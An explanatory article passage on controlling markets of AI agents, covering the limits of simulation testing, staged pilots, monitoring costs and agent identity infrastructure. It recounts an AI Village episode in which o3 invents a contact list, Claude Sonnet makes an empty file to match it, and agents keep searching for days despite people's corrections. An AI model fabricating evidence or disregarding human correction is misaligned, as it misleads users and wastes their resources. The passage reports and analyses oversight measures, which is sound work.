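A simulation covers only the partners and conditions its designers include. A company about to join a marketplace can't put its competitors' agents into its own simulation. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace require joint tests in a shared environment. Without such tests, a company has to invent plausible partners or use copies of its own agent. A copy would have exposed the fault in bordeebook's pricing rule, but it can't show how an unfamiliar agent will behave. Test results also go out of date. A booking agent that passed its tests against a handful of competitors may face dozens six months later, some of which have adapted to it.

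In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for such gaps by multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. This doesn't work if the failure never occurred in the simulation, because any factor times zero is zero. Even with a perfect simulation, a failure rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible after 100 runs without a failure.

Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately provoking rare failures to find them, then moving from simulation to a realistic but isolated test, a small pilot and finally a monitored launch. They add that pilots often have more human supervision than the final system, which can hide problems that appear when supervision decreases.

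### Mostly proposals so far

Reid and colleagues collected their controls from other research and did not test them together. The oldest controls have the best evidence. Companies have long limited what each employee or program may do, and stock exchanges have used trading halts for decades. For markets of AI agents, the evidence comes mainly from simulations, such as Kohli's test of staged trading and varied risk rules. In open environments, much of the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist, and there are no good tests of whether the controls work. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, current evaluations fail to measure what agents can do, or tend to do, in groups.

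One real episode counts against relying on varied models, a popular control. In the AI Village, a public experiment where models from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that mixing models did not stop the error from spreading. They think labelling each file with its origin would have helped, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from this episode.

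### Who would pay

Suppose that monitoring a marketplace costs $100,000 a year and saves each of its 20 sellers $10,000. The sellers would save $200,000 in total, but no seller would pay for the monitoring alone. The marketplace can fund it by charging each seller $5,000 a year as a condition of entry.

The operator also needs a reason to do so. It has one if wild price swings drive customers away, but perhaps not if sellers keep prices high. In the two-seller market that economists use to study pricing programs, an operator that took 10% of sales revenue would earn about $14 a round at either the competitive or the monopoly price, because the higher price makes up for the lost sales. A regulator would probably have to require the monitoring. Customers might then pay part of the cost through higher fees, though they would also gain the most from lower prices.

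In open environments, nobody can charge an entry fee to pay for shared services such as verifiable identities for agents. The technical standards for these identities exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to verify websites, and suggest that a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents. No such body has taken this on. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business by calling a halt across several platforms.

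Reid and colleagues argue that this infrastructure is cheaper to build now than to add once large numbers of agents depend on the existing arrangements. But many of the organisations that would have to pay for it now don't yet have the problem it is meant to solve. In mid-2026, the companies the researchers consulted rarely connected their agents to one another on purpose, and their customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time.
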